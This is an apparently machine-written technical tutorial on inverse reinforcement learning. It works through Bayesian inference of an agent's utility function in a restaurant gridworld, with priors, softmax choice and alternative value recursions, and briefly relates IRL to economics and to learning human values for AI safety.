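# Inverse reinforcement learning in gridworlds: inferring an agent's utility function from its choices

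## What it means to infer a utility function from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants by observing what it does. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a piece of software. An observer who knows the agent's situation watches it act and looks for a utility function (the numbers for how much the agent values each state or step) that would account for its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. IRL is called "inverse" because it starts with the behaviour and infers the reward. Machine-learning researchers usually use "reward function" where economists use "utility function", and here the two terms mean the same thing.

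People often make such inferences informally. Someone who walks past two cafés to reach a third probably likes the third best, though she may not have noticed the other two or may have thought they were shut. IRL turns the inference about her preference into a calculation, and much of the difficulty comes from the possibility that she didn't notice the other cafés.

### The parts of a decision problem

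IRL researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has four parts: the states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each action leading to each state, and a utility for each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. For example, a one-player board game with dice is an MDP. The positions are the states, the legal moves are the actions, the dice determine the probabilities, and winning provides the utility.

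A gridworld is an MDP whose states are the cells of a grid and whose actions are moves to adjacent cells. In the online book *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and Filan (2017) use one in which Bob leaves work and walks through a few streets, moving up, down, left or right, to find somewhere to eat. Bob's utility function gives 2 for eating at the noodle shop, say, and −0.1 for each move. The −0.1 is the time cost, which represents Bob's preference for a shorter walk.

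A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, part of Bob's policy might be to go right nine times out of ten at a particular corner. A policy covers more than a plan in the everyday sense, because it includes the corners that Bob never expects to reach.

The action value, which textbooks write as $Q(s,a)$, is the total expected utility of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then continuing. Suppose the noodle shop lies two cells to Bob's right on an otherwise empty street, and that Bob heads straight for it whenever he can. Going right is then worth 2 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.8. Going left first means four moves in all instead of two, so it is worth 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. Either move costs 0.1 at the moment Bob makes it. The whole difference between them lies in what comes afterwards, and that is why an observer who wants to make sense of a single step has to think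 about the rest of the walk. (Many treatments also shrink later utilities by a discount factor, which keeps the sum finite when the process never ends. Bob's walk ends at a restaurant, so a plain sum will do.)

### From utility to behaviour, and back

In the forward problem, the utility function is known and the task is to find the behaviour. With Bob's numbers, one compares 1.8 with 1.6 and predicts that he goes right. In the inverse problem, the map and the moves are known, but the utility function is not. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) describes the data as a log of states, actions and next states without rewards, and says the missing rewards are what make the problem "inverse". *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) similarly defines the task as finding the reward function that best explains a set of recorded paths, given an MDP with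 its reward function removed.

The forward problem has a single answer, except when actions tie, but many utility functions can explain the same behaviour equally well. Bob would step to the right if the noodle shop were worth 2 to him, but also if it were worth 3 or 20, or if he cared nothing for noodles and were on his way to something further along the street. One can add a criterion that singles out one utility function, or keep several and assign each a probability. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) took the second approach, combining prior knowledge with an expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions. The probabilities better reflect what a handful of moves can establish, and in a small world they are easy to compute.

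Either way, the observer has to solve the forward problem to solve the inverse one. For each candidate utility function, the observer works out how an agent with that function would behave and compares the prediction with what the agent did. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that repeating this takes a lot of computation in large problems. A single sweep of the standard method for solving an MDP takes on the order of $|A||S|^2$ arithmetic operations, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|S|$ the number of states. On a grid with forty open cells and four moves, that is about 6,400 operations, which a computer can do almost instantly. With millions of states, the computation is infeasible without approximation.

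### One choice and two candidates

Comparing predictions with behaviour is an application of Bayes' rule, which a single choice can illustrate. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* has a second diner, Tom, who must choose between an Italian restaurant and a French one. Suppose an observer considers just two candidate utility functions, in which Tom values either the Italian at 1 and the French at 0, or the reverse. The observer has no reason to favour either candidate, so each has a prior probability of 0.5. Tom then picks the Italian.

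To learn anything from this the observer needs to know how likely the choice was under each candidate. A common assumption is softmax choice: the agent takes each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\alpha \times \text{action value})$. The noise parameter $\alpha$ measures how reliably the agent picks the better action, with 0 for pure chance and large values for near-perfection. Nothing follows Tom's meal, so the action value is just the utility of the restaurant. At $\alpha = 1$, a Tom who prefers Italian picks it with probability

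$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+e^{0}} = \frac{2.718}{3.718} \approx 0.73,$$

and a Tom who prefers French picks it with probability $1/3.718 \approx 0.27$. These two numbers are the likelihoods. Bayes' rule says to multiply each prior by its likelihood and then rescale so that the results sum to 1:

$$P(\text{candidate} \mid \text{choice}) = \frac{P(\text{choice} \mid \text{candidate})\,P(\text{candidate})}{\sum_{\text{all candidates}} P(\text{choice} \mid \text{candidate})\,P(\text{candidate})}.$$

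| Candidate utility | Prior | Likelihood of "Italian" | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian 1, French 0 | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.366 | 0.731 |
| Italian 0, French 1 | 0.5 | 0.269 | 0.134 | 0.269 |

So the posterior probability that Tom prefers Italian is 0.73. The likelihood is also 0.73 in this example, but only because the two candidates are mirror images and start out equally probable. The likelihood is how often Tom would choose Italian if he preferred it, while the posterior is how confident the observer should now be that Tom does prefer it. To find the probability that Tom chooses Italian tomorrow, the observer has to average over both candidates, which gives 0.731 × 0.731 + 0.269 × 0.269, or about 0.61.

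The posterior depends on the observer's assumptions. An observer who began 90% sure that Tom prefers French would end with a probability of 0.23 that he prefers Italian, still favouring French but less strongly. The book gives Tom utilities of 10 and 0. With those in place of 1 and 0, the same single choice raises the posterior from 0.5 to above 0.9999, because a Tom who cared that much would almost never choose the restaurant he liked less. The posterior also depends on which candidates are included, since it compares only those. If we add a Tom who likes both restaurants equally and give all three candidates a prior of one third, "prefers Italian" reaches only 0.49. The indifferent Tom stays at exactly one third, because he picks Italian half the time, which is also the average over the three candidates.

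The choice model needs noise because Tom may not choose the same cuisine every evening. If he always took the better option, one Italian meal would raise the posterior to 1. A French meal the next evening would then leave both candidates with probability zero, and Bayes' rule could not normalise the posterior. Under softmax choice with $\alpha = 1$, the two evenings cancel and the observer is back at 0.5, which seems right. Two Italian evenings would have raised the posterior to 0.88 and three to 0.95, provided Tom chooses independently each time.

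### Why not simply copy the behaviour?

An observer who only wants to predict what Tom or Bob will do next could record what the agent does in each state and expect it to do the same again. Machine-learning researchers call this imitation learning or behavioural cloning. It takes less work than inferring a utility function and needs no theory of what the agent is after. It may well be the better choice for an agent who keeps facing the same situation.

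"Bob goes right" stops being a useful prediction when the map changes. Suppose somebody builds a wall across the street between Bob and the noodle shop, so that he can no longer move right. An observer who has inferred that noodles are worth 2 to Bob, doughnuts 1 and each move −0.1 can still predict that he will take the detour to the noodle shop as long as it is fewer than ten moves longer than the walk to the nearest doughnut shop.

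A map can also change so that every old move remains possible but some become bad choices. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* gives the example of a hiker, Alice, who starts just above a steep hill and wants to reach a peak to the east. The peak is worth 10 to her, falling down the hill −10, and each step −0.1. In dry weather she first moves right, along the edge. When the ground is slippery, she has a 10% chance at each step of going sideways from her intended direction, so she first moves up, away from the edge, although her utility function has not changed. Someone who had copied her dry-weather policy would still send her along the edge. Arora and Doshi make the general argument, which they credit to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that a slight change in the environment, such as a new noise level in the transitions, can make a learned policy unusable while the reward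 function still applies.

Economists have practical reasons to infer preferences from behaviour. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest tax rates on new cars. The rate has varied little, so past data alone can't show what a large cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred consumers' preferences from how Danes owned and traded cars under the high tax, then computed what the same consumers would do under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. These outcomes were computed, not observed, so they can be no more reliable than the inferred preferences. Barnes and colleagues (2024) used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance and hills.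 Rawat and Rust report that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

This advantage depends on an assumption about how the agent chooses. A copied policy can predict Bob's moves correctly even if Bob is confused. An inferred utility function is less reliable in that case, because the observer derived it by assuming that Bob's moves more or less serve his ends. Even if the agent is perfectly sensible, the observer has to assign the utility to the right thing. In the original story, Tom cares only about pizza and would go to the French restaurant if it served any. An observer who concludes "Tom values the Italian restaurant at 1" will predict his dinners correctly until the French restaurant adds pizza to its menu. "Tom values pizza at 1" fits a single evening's choice equally well, and it remains correct after the menu changes.

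### Where the problem comes from

Economists were working on a version of this problem well before it was called inverse reinforcement learning. In structural estimation, a researcher assumes that people maximise some utility function and estimates that function from their choices. Rawat and Rust trace the methods to McFadden (1973) and, for sequences of choices over time, to Rust (1987). Economists explain noisy choices by assuming that Tom always does what is best for him, but that his mood and other things the observer can't see add a random amount to the value of each restaurant every evening. If those random amounts follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, with unit scale, then the Italian restaurant at 1 beats the French one at 0 on 73% of evenings, the same figure that softmax gives. The "maximum entropy" version of IRL instead gives the agent a bonus for keeping its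 behaviour varied. Kang proves that the two models lead to the same choice probabilities, even for whole sequences of choices, when the random amounts and the bonus have matching scales, so no amount of data on states and actions could show which explanation is true.

In machine learning, the usual starting point is Russell (1998), *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Russell asked, roughly, how to determine the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its physical environment. He had human and animal behaviour in mind as well as machines. Two years later, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked the problem out for MDPs. They characterised the set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, found that the set is large, and proposed choosing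 the one that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies. Two of their three algorithms need the agent's entire policy. The third needs only a finite set of observed paths, which is all an observer normally has.

Cognitive scientists arrived at the same mathematics by asking how people infer a stranger's goal from their movements. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed that the observer has an intuitive theory of how a rational agent would plan, and inverts it using Bayes' rule. On this view, IRL partly describes something people already do. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) applied the Bayesian approach to more practical questions, such as which jobs or activities a person would find rewarding.

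Inverse reinforcement learning is relevant to AI safety because reward functions are hard to write by hand. A chess program can have 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but there is no obvious formula for a clean table, let alone for what people value in general. Russell has been the most notable advocate of having AI systems learn human values from human behaviour instead, according to an Alignment Forum post by Evans and a co-author. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models this idea as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but the robot does not know at the start what that reward is. A person who knows that the robot is trying to learn has a reason to act in ways that teach it, whereas Bob walks to dinner without considering who may be watching.

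## Setting up the gridworld, the candidate utilities and the prior

*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* places Bob on a grid six cells wide and eight cells high. In the map below, `#` is a building and a dot is street. V is a vegetarian salad bar (Veg), N is a noodle shop (Noodle), and DS and DN are two branches of a doughnut chain, Donut South and Donut North. Bob starts at S. J marks a junction and B marks the cell beside Donut North, and both are ordinary street cells.

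```
#   #   #   #   V   #
#   #   #   .   .   .
#   #   DN  B   #   .
#   #   #   .   #   .
#   #   #   J   .   .
#   #   #   .   #   N
.   .   .   S   #   #
DS  #   #   .   #   #
```

| Restaurant | Moves from S | Shortest walk |
|---|---|---|
| Donut South | 4 | left 3, down 1 |
| Donut North | 5 | up 4, left 1 |
| Noodle | 5 | up 2, right 2, down 1 |
| Veg | 7 | up 5, right 1, up 1 |

Three rules make the problem small enough to work by hand. Bob may not turn back to the cell he has just left, a restriction the book adopts in its later examples. He has at most eight moves, since the book gives him nine time steps and he needs the last one for the meal. He also never makes a move that would leave him unable to reach a restaurant in time. The book does not include this last rule, so a careless Bob there can wander into the dead end below S.

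Only four walks are then possible, one to each restaurant. There is a second way to Veg, turning right at the junction and going up the eastern street, but it takes nine moves. So Bob has a real choice in just three cells:

- at the start, he can go left to Donut South or up;
- at the junction, he can go up or turn right to Noodle;
- beside Donut North, he can go left into it or carry on up to Veg.

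The rules remove some evidence, since walking into the dead end would reveal that Bob chooses carelessly, and here he can't do that. They also simplify the state. With a time limit and a ban on turning back, Bob's available moves normally depend on the time left and the cell he came from, and the book's program stores both. On the four remaining walks, he can reach each cell in only one way, after a fixed number of moves, so the observer needs only his position.

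### Three candidates

Suppose the observer considers three possible utility functions for Bob, one for each favourite food. Each function assigns 3 to the favourite and 1 to each of the other two foods, and subtracts 0.1 for each move.

| Candidate | Doughnuts (either branch) | Veg | Noodle | Each move | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donut lover | 3 | 1 | 1 | −0.1 | 1/3 |
| Veg lover | 1 | 3 | 1 | −0.1 | 1/3 |
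| Noodle lover | 1 | 1 | 3 | −0.1 | 1/3 |

Subtracting the cost of the walk gives the total utility of each outing:

| Candidate | Donut South | Donut North | Noodle | Veg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donut lover | 2.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Veg lover | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Noodle lover | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.3 |

Eating his favourite food is worth twenty extra moves to each Bob, and no restaurant is more than three moves further away than another, so distance never keeps a Bob from his favourite. Distance does determine which of the two doughnut shops is the better choice. None of the three Bobs would choose Donut North if he chose perfectly, but for the donut lover the mistake lowers utility by only 0.1.

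### What the observer has to know already

In the classical version of the problem, as Arora and Doshi describe it, the observer sees the agent's whole path and knows everything in the MDP except the utilities. In Bob's case, the observer knows the street map and knows that a step to the right takes Bob right.

It also means knowing what Bob's options are, which is easy to get wrong. If Bob had ten moves instead of eight, he could take the nine-move route to Veg, so turning right at the junction would no longer prove he was heading to Noodle.

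In the book, the observer also assumes that Bob knows the streets and the restaurants nearby. Without that assumption, a visit to Donut North might only mean that he had never heard of Donut South. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain a similar walk past the nearer branch, without saying whether the agent knew the area, one person wrote, "He did not know there was a closer location". To allow for this, an observer needs to model the agent's beliefs as well as his tastes.

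Ramachandran and Amir explicitly state two further assumptions in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The first is that the agent is trying to collect as much reward as he can, and is not experimenting to find out what is there. The second is that his policy stays the same over time. Bob would violate the first assumption if he tried the salad bar once out of curiosity, and the second if he got sick of doughnuts after three evenings.

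### What should carry a utility?

The map has 20 open cells, of which 16 are street and four are restaurants. If utility doesn't depend on the action, the most general choice is a separate utility for each cell, which gives 20 unknown numbers. Ramachandran and Amir give each state its own reward in this way. They leave actions out because the data usually contain little information about the value of particular actions, and the extra freedom would make overfitting (fitting chance patterns in the data) more likely.

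The alternative is a utility for each type of place. Arora and Doshi write this kind of reward function as a weighted sum of features. For Bob it would be

$$U(s) = w_D\,\phi_D(s) + w_V\,\phi_V(s) + w_N\,\phi_N(s) + w_T\,\phi_T(s),$$

where $\phi_D(s)$ is 1 if cell $s$ is a doughnut shop and 0 otherwise, and the other features do the same for Veg, Noodle and street. The donut lover has the weights 3, 1, 1 and −0.1. Twenty unknowns have become four.

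If the branches share one utility, the observer can learn about Donut North from a visit to Donut South, and can predict what Bob will do when the chain opens a third branch elsewhere. If each cell has its own utility, the observer learns nothing about one branch from a visit to the other unless the prior links them. Separate utilities also allow odd explanations, such as Bob walking north because he likes the pavement above the junction.

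Using features requires the observer to know beforehand what Bob cares about. If he goes to Donut North for its window seats, a model that gives every doughnut shop the same value can't represent that. For a handful of walks on a map of familiar kinds of place, the shared value seems the better choice, though it is a substantive assumption about Bob.

### Fixed or unknown time cost

Fixing the time cost sets a scale for the other utilities. The observer needs one because multiplying every utility by ten, time cost included, leaves a perfect chooser's behaviour unchanged. Fixing the time cost also leaves fewer unknowns to estimate. In an example about procrastination, the book similarly holds the costs of waiting and working constant and infers the reward for finishing, the noise parameter and how strongly the agent discounts later rewards.

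The drawback is that a fixed cost rules out some reasonable explanations. Let the time cost be $t$. The Veg lover prefers Veg to Donut South when

$$3 - 7t > 1 - 4t, \quad\text{that is, when } t < \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

When $t$ is above that value, he eats doughnuts to avoid the walk. An observer who sees Bob at Donut South and has fixed $t$ at 0.1 will conclude that he likes doughnuts, but one who leaves $t$ open has to consider that he may be tired or have a bad knee. Fixing $t$ is sensible when there is separate evidence for it, such as how far Bob will walk to save a known amount of money. Otherwise, it makes the conclusion about his tastes look more certain than it is.

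### A short list or a continuous range

A continuous range of utilities for noodles is more realistic than a choice between exactly 1 and exactly 3. Evans and colleagues start from such a range in their own version of the restaurant problem, with a uniform prior on a bounded interval for each unknown. To do the calculation, they replace each interval with a grid of separate values and go through every combination.

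The number of combinations grows fast. If each of the three foods can be worth 1, 2 or 3, there are 27 tables. With ten possible values each there are 1,000, and ten possible time costs make it 10,000, which a computer can still handle easily. With a separate utility for each of the 20 cells and ten values for each, there are $10^{20}$, so the observer needs sampling methods. Three tables are few enough to follow every number by hand, but they leave out most of the preferences Bob could have.

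### Choosing the prior

Giving each candidate a prior probability of one third is neutral only among the three candidates the observer has chosen to list. Of the 27 tables, five make Doughnuts the sole favourite, five Veg and five Noodle, while the remaining 12 have a tie for first place. A uniform prior over tables therefore assigns a 44% probability to Bob having no single favourite, which the three-candidate list excludes.

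The choice between assigning values to cells and assigning them to types has a similar side effect. Suppose the values are independent and uniform on a continuous range. If the branches share one value, doughnuts are Bob's favourite food with probability 1/3. If each branch has its own value, the probability that his favourite restaurant is a doughnut shop is 1/2, because the chain has two of the four restaurants.

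Ramachandran and Amir propose several priors for the case where each state has its own reward $r$. Most treat the states' rewards as independent.

| Prior on each reward | Case it suits |
|---|---|
| Uniform between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ | Nothing is known except a limit on the size of rewards |
| Flat over all real numbers | Nothing is known, and the observer does not want to name a limit |
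| Gaussian, proportional to $e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}$ | Most states have negligible reward |
| Laplacian, proportional to $e^{-\lvert r\rvert/2\sigma}$ | Most states have negligible reward |
| Beta, with peaks at the low and high ends | Most states have low reward and a few are goals |

The flat prior is risky with so little data. Its total is infinite, which is harmless if the observations make extreme values improbable. One walk to Donut South doesn't make them improbable, because the walk is about as likely with a doughnut value of a thousand as with a value of a million. The posterior therefore has an infinite total too and cannot yield probabilities.

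The Gaussian and the Laplacian both favour rewards near zero, but the Laplacian gives large rewards more probability. With $\sigma = 1$, a reward of 3 has about a ninetieth of the density of a reward of 0 under the Gaussian, and more than a fifth under the Laplacian. The Laplacian therefore suits a map where nearly every cell is worth nothing and one or two are worth a lot. If one insists on a utility per cell, the Beta prior describes Bob's map best, because most cells are street and a few are destinations. But it covers only rewards from 0 to $R_{\max}$, so the observer has to shift the scale or handle the negative utility of each time step separately.

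For adventure games, in which an agent collects treasure and avoids guards and traps, Ramachandran and Amir drop independence. Similar states in such a game tend to have similar rewards. They use a prior borrowed from the physics of magnets, the Ising model:

$$P(R) \propto \exp\Big(-J\sum_{(s,s')} R(s)R(s') - H\sum_s R(s)\Big),$$

where the first sum runs over neighbouring pairs of states, $J$ sets how strongly neighbours influence each other and $H$ pushes all the rewards up or down. (With these signs, $J$ has to be negative if neighbours are to resemble each other.) In their simulated games this prior recovered the rewards significantly better than the uniform and Gaussian ones. It would be a poor choice for Bob, since a good restaurant does nothing for the pavement outside.

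An observer who picks one "best" utility function without stating a prior has usually made a choice equivalent to one, so omitting the prior rarely makes a method more objective. Ramachandran and Amir prove that Ng and Russell's original algorithm, given a complete optimal policy, returns the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior. In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim (2011) extend the point to most earlier IRL algorithms by fitting them into a single Bayesian framework.

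The prior's influence depends on the noise parameter. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, began with a uniform prior in their gridworlds and then found it useful to favour simple reward functions, with mostly zero rewards. But they had set the noise parameter at 50, which made likelihoods differ so much between candidates that the prior had little effect, and they had to change their search procedure to give it any weight. If two candidates predict exactly the same walks, however, their relative probabilities remain the same as in the prior.

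### When the true utility is missing

Because the posterior compares only the listed candidates, one of them can look nearly certain even when all of them are wrong. The error may not affect predictions at first. In the book's first version of the problem, suppose Bob values Veg at 3, Noodle at 2 and doughnuts at 1, which matches none of the three tables. He walks to Veg, and the observer concludes that he is a "Veg lover" and correctly predicts his choice for the next evening. If Veg then closes for repairs, the observer will predict Donut South, which is worth 0.6 to the Veg lover in the table, against 0.5 for Noodle. The real Bob will go to Noodle, which is worth 1.5 to him, against 0.6 for Donut South.

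A worse case is a Bob who values Donut North at 3 and everything else, Donut South included, at 1. He goes to Donut North practically every evening. Suppose he and all three candidates choose by softmax with a noise parameter of 5. At the start, the donut lover compares 2.6 for going left with almost exactly 2.5 for going up, so he goes up with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{5\times 0.1}} \approx 0.38,$$

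and from there he almost always ends up at Donut North. The Veg lover and the Noodle lover would each end up there less than once in 8,000 evenings. A single visit therefore lifts the donut lover's posterior from one third to above 0.999.

The observer is now nearly certain and still predicts Donut South for tomorrow, with probability 0.62. After ten visits to Donut North in a row, the posterior is even closer to 1 and the prediction is unchanged, although a donut lover would produce those ten visits only about once in 17,000 tries. Such a low likelihood is a warning sign, but rescaling the posterior to sum to 1 hides it, so it's worth checking the likelihoods before rescaling.

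Giving each branch its own value fixes this. Evans and colleagues did so in one of their experiments, and people suggested the same explanation unprompted. One wrote, "He might also enjoy the second donut shop more than the first."

Adding more candidates doesn't help when none of them can take the form of the true utility. In one of the gridworlds that Topper and colleagues used, an agent has to bring coffee to an office. Reaching the office is rewarded only if the agent has already picked up the coffee, so no single value for the office cell is correct. Topper and colleagues cite Memarian and colleagues (2020), who found that standard methods do poorly on such problems and often infer no reward at all. The candidates that Topper and colleagues used include a small memory of what has happened so far. An agent trained on the inferred reward function averaged a reward of 0.68 per episode,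 against 0.55 for the noisy expert it had learned from. But they supplied the correct number of memory states and the possible reward values in advance, so the true function was already among the candidates.

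## Predicting what a noisy agent with a given utility would do

To compare the three candidates with Bob's walk, an observer first has to predict how Bob would walk under each one. The observer computes the action value of every move Bob could make, then uses the softmax rule to turn those values into probabilities. Researchers compute action values in at least three ways, and the choice among them can change which direction Bob is more likely to take first.

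### Working backwards from the restaurants

The value of Bob's first step depends on what he does afterwards, so it is easiest to work backwards from the end. If the donut lover is in cell B, beside Donut North, turning left gives him 3 for the donuts minus 0.1 for the move, or 2.9. Continuing up to Veg gives him 1 minus 0.3 for three moves, or 0.7. Cell B is therefore worth 2.9 to him, provided he makes the better choice there.

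At the junction, going up takes two moves and brings him to B, so it is worth −0.2 + 2.9 = 2.7. Turning right takes three moves and ends with noodles, which he values at 1, so it is worth 0.7. At the start, going up takes two moves and brings him to the junction, so it is worth 2.5. Going left takes four moves and ends at Donut South, so it is worth 3 − 0.4 = 2.6.

The general rule is

$$Q(s,a) = U(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a),$$

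where $U(s,a)$ is the utility of the step itself and $V(s)$ is the value of arriving in state $s$. On Bob's map each move leads to exactly one cell, so the sum has a single term. Nothing follows the meal, so the recursion stops there. The same steps give the values for the other two candidates:

| Candidate | Start: left | Start: up | Junction: up | Junction: right | Beside Donut North: left | Beside Donut North: up |
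|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donut lover | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| Veg lover | 0.6 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Noodle lover | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

An action's value includes only future utility. The donut lover's trip to Donut North is worth 2.5 at the start and 2.9 when he is next to it, because he has already made four of the five moves and the utility he lost on them no longer counts. The table also includes choices that a perfect chooser would never face. For example, a noisy noodle lover sometimes ends up beside Donut North, and the observer needs to know what he would do next.

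Working backwards can also save a lot of computation. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* illustrates this with an agent on a number line who can step left, step right or stay put. If a program plans by following every possible sequence of steps, each extra step triples the number of sequences. But many sequences reach the same point after the same number of steps. For example, three of them are back at the starting point after two steps, and the value of being there is the same for all three. If the program stores every value it computes, the work grows only polynomially with the number of states and the time available. Storing values wouldn't reduce the work on Bob's map, because his four walks never rejoin after they separate.

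### From action values to choice probabilities

When there are two options, the softmax probabilities depend only on the gap between their action values:

$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\,(Q_{\text{left}}-Q_{\text{up}})}}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, which makes Bob noisy enough for his mistakes to show, the donut lover's gap of 0.1 at the start gives $1/(1+e^{-0.1}) \approx 0.525$. The other choices follow in the same way:

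| Candidate | Left at the start | Up at the junction | Left beside Donut North |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donut lover | 0.525 | 0.881 | 0.900 |
| Veg lover | 0.154 | 0.858 | 0.142 |
| Noodle lover | 0.130 | 0.119 | 0.550 |

At the start, the donut lover chooses the worse action almost half the time, because it lowers his expected utility by only 0.1. Beside Donut North, a mistake lowers it by 2.2, and he makes it only one time in ten. Under softmax noise with the same $\alpha$, Bob's error rate therefore falls as the difference in expected utility between his actions grows.

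Multiplying the probabilities along a walk gives the chance of the whole walk. The donut lover reaches Donut North with probability 0.475 × 0.881 × 0.900, or 0.377. For all the restaurants:

| Candidate | Donut South | Donut North | Noodle | Veg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donut lover | 0.525 | 0.377 | 0.057 | 0.042 |
| Veg lover | 0.154 | 0.103 | 0.120 | 0.623 |
| Noodle lover | 0.130 | 0.057 | 0.766 | 0.047 |

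The book defends softmax as a simple and tractable model of imperfect choice that researchers have tested on people. In its restaurant program, the book sets $\alpha$ to 100, so Bob chooses almost perfectly. At that setting, the donut lover would go left at the start more than 9,999 times in 10,000, although the two donut shops differ in distance by only one move.

### What Bob expects of himself later on

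The action values assume that Bob will choose perfectly from the next corner onwards, even though the softmax rule makes him choose imperfectly at every corner. So Bob doesn't account for his own future mistakes when he evaluates an action.

This is nevertheless a standard model. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adopt it and trace it to Ramachandran and Amir. They define an action's value as the expected return from taking it now and following the optimal policy afterwards. Two other models keep the softmax rule and the formula for $Q(s,a)$ but replace the maximum in $V(s)$ with something else. Writing $C(a \mid s)$ for the softmax probability of action $a$ in state $s$, the recursions are:

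| Model | Value of arriving in state $s$ |
|---|---|
| Perfect play later | $V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a)$ |
| Foreseen noise | $V(s) = \sum_a C(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a)$ |
| Log-sum-exp | $V(s) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log \sum_a e^{\alpha Q(s,a)}$ |

*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* models agents who foresee their own noise. When Bob evaluates a move, he averages over what he will actually do at the later corners, including his mistakes. Maximum causal entropy IRL and Rust's dynamic discrete choice models, the economists' version of the problem, use log-sum-exp values.

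For the donut lover at $\alpha = 1$, the recursions give:

| | Perfect play later | Foreseen noise | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of being beside Donut North | 2.90 | 2.68 | 3.01 |
| Value of being at the junction | 2.70 | 2.22 | 2.92 |
| Start: up | 2.50 | 2.02 | 2.72 |
| Start: left | 2.60 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| Probability of going left at the start | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The value of going left is the same in every column because Bob has no more decisions to make on the way to Donut South. If he goes up, he still has two decisions to make, and whether that is good or bad for him depends on the model.

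If Bob foresees that his choices will be noisy, he treats later decisions as chances to make mistakes. Beside Donut North he expects to walk on to Veg one time in ten, which would lower his utility by 2.2, so the value of being there falls from 2.90 to 2.68. The chance of turning right by mistake at the junction takes off another 0.26. Going up is now worth 2.02 instead of 2.50, so he takes the simpler route, left, 64% of the time.

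With log-sum-exp values, a move is worth more if it leaves Bob a choice later. Economists treat the noise as Bob's mood, which adds zero on average, and assume he always does what suits him best at that moment. Beside Donut North, he usually takes the doughnuts, but when he wants a salad enough, he can walk on to Veg and be better off. That possibility raises the value of being beside Donut North by 0.105. The choice at the junction adds another 0.115, so going up is worth 2.72, more than going left. Bob therefore goes left only 47% of the time, even though the doughnuts are one move closer that way.

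The maximum-entropy account derives the same values differently. Bob's average utility from the decision beside Donut North is 2.68, as it is when he foresees his noise. A bonus of 0.325 for varied behaviour raises the value to 3.01. The bonus is the entropy of his choice, a measure of how unpredictable it is, divided by the noise parameter $\alpha$, which is 1 here.

Heim (2019), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the log-sum-exp calculation becomes value iteration, the standard way of solving an MDP, if one replaces the log-sum-exp with a maximum. The guide uses "softmax" for the log-sum-exp function rather than the choice rule, which can confuse newcomers. The excess of the log-sum-exp over the maximum shrinks as the gap between two options grows, but the guide has a sign error and describes the excess as growing. At $\alpha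 = 1$, the excess is 0.69 when the options are equally good and 0.105 for the gap of 2.2 beside Donut North.

These models are easy to mix up, because all of them use the same formula for the choice itself. A survey by Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, lists Ramachandran and Amir's method among those that use maximum entropy, although its action values assume perfect play later. The difference matters less as the agent becomes more reliable. For the donut lover, the probability of going left at the start is:

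| $\alpha$ | Perfect play later | Foreseen noise | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The middle column falls before it rises. At $\alpha = 2$, later mistakes are a much smaller risk for Bob than at $\alpha = 1$, but he is still too noisy for the one-move difference between the shops to affect his choice much. By $\alpha = 5$ he hardly ever makes the serious mistakes, and the models' predictions agree to two decimal places.

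For a very noisy agent, the observer has to decide what the noise represents. If Bob misses turnings, a visit to Veg is a mistake, and the observer must also decide whether Bob knows he makes such mistakes. If his tastes vary from evening to evening, a visit to Veg may be what he wanted, and log-sum-exp is the better description. Even with the utilities and $\alpha$ known, settling this from his choices at the first corner would take a few hundred evenings, because it requires telling a probability of 0.52 from one of 0.47.

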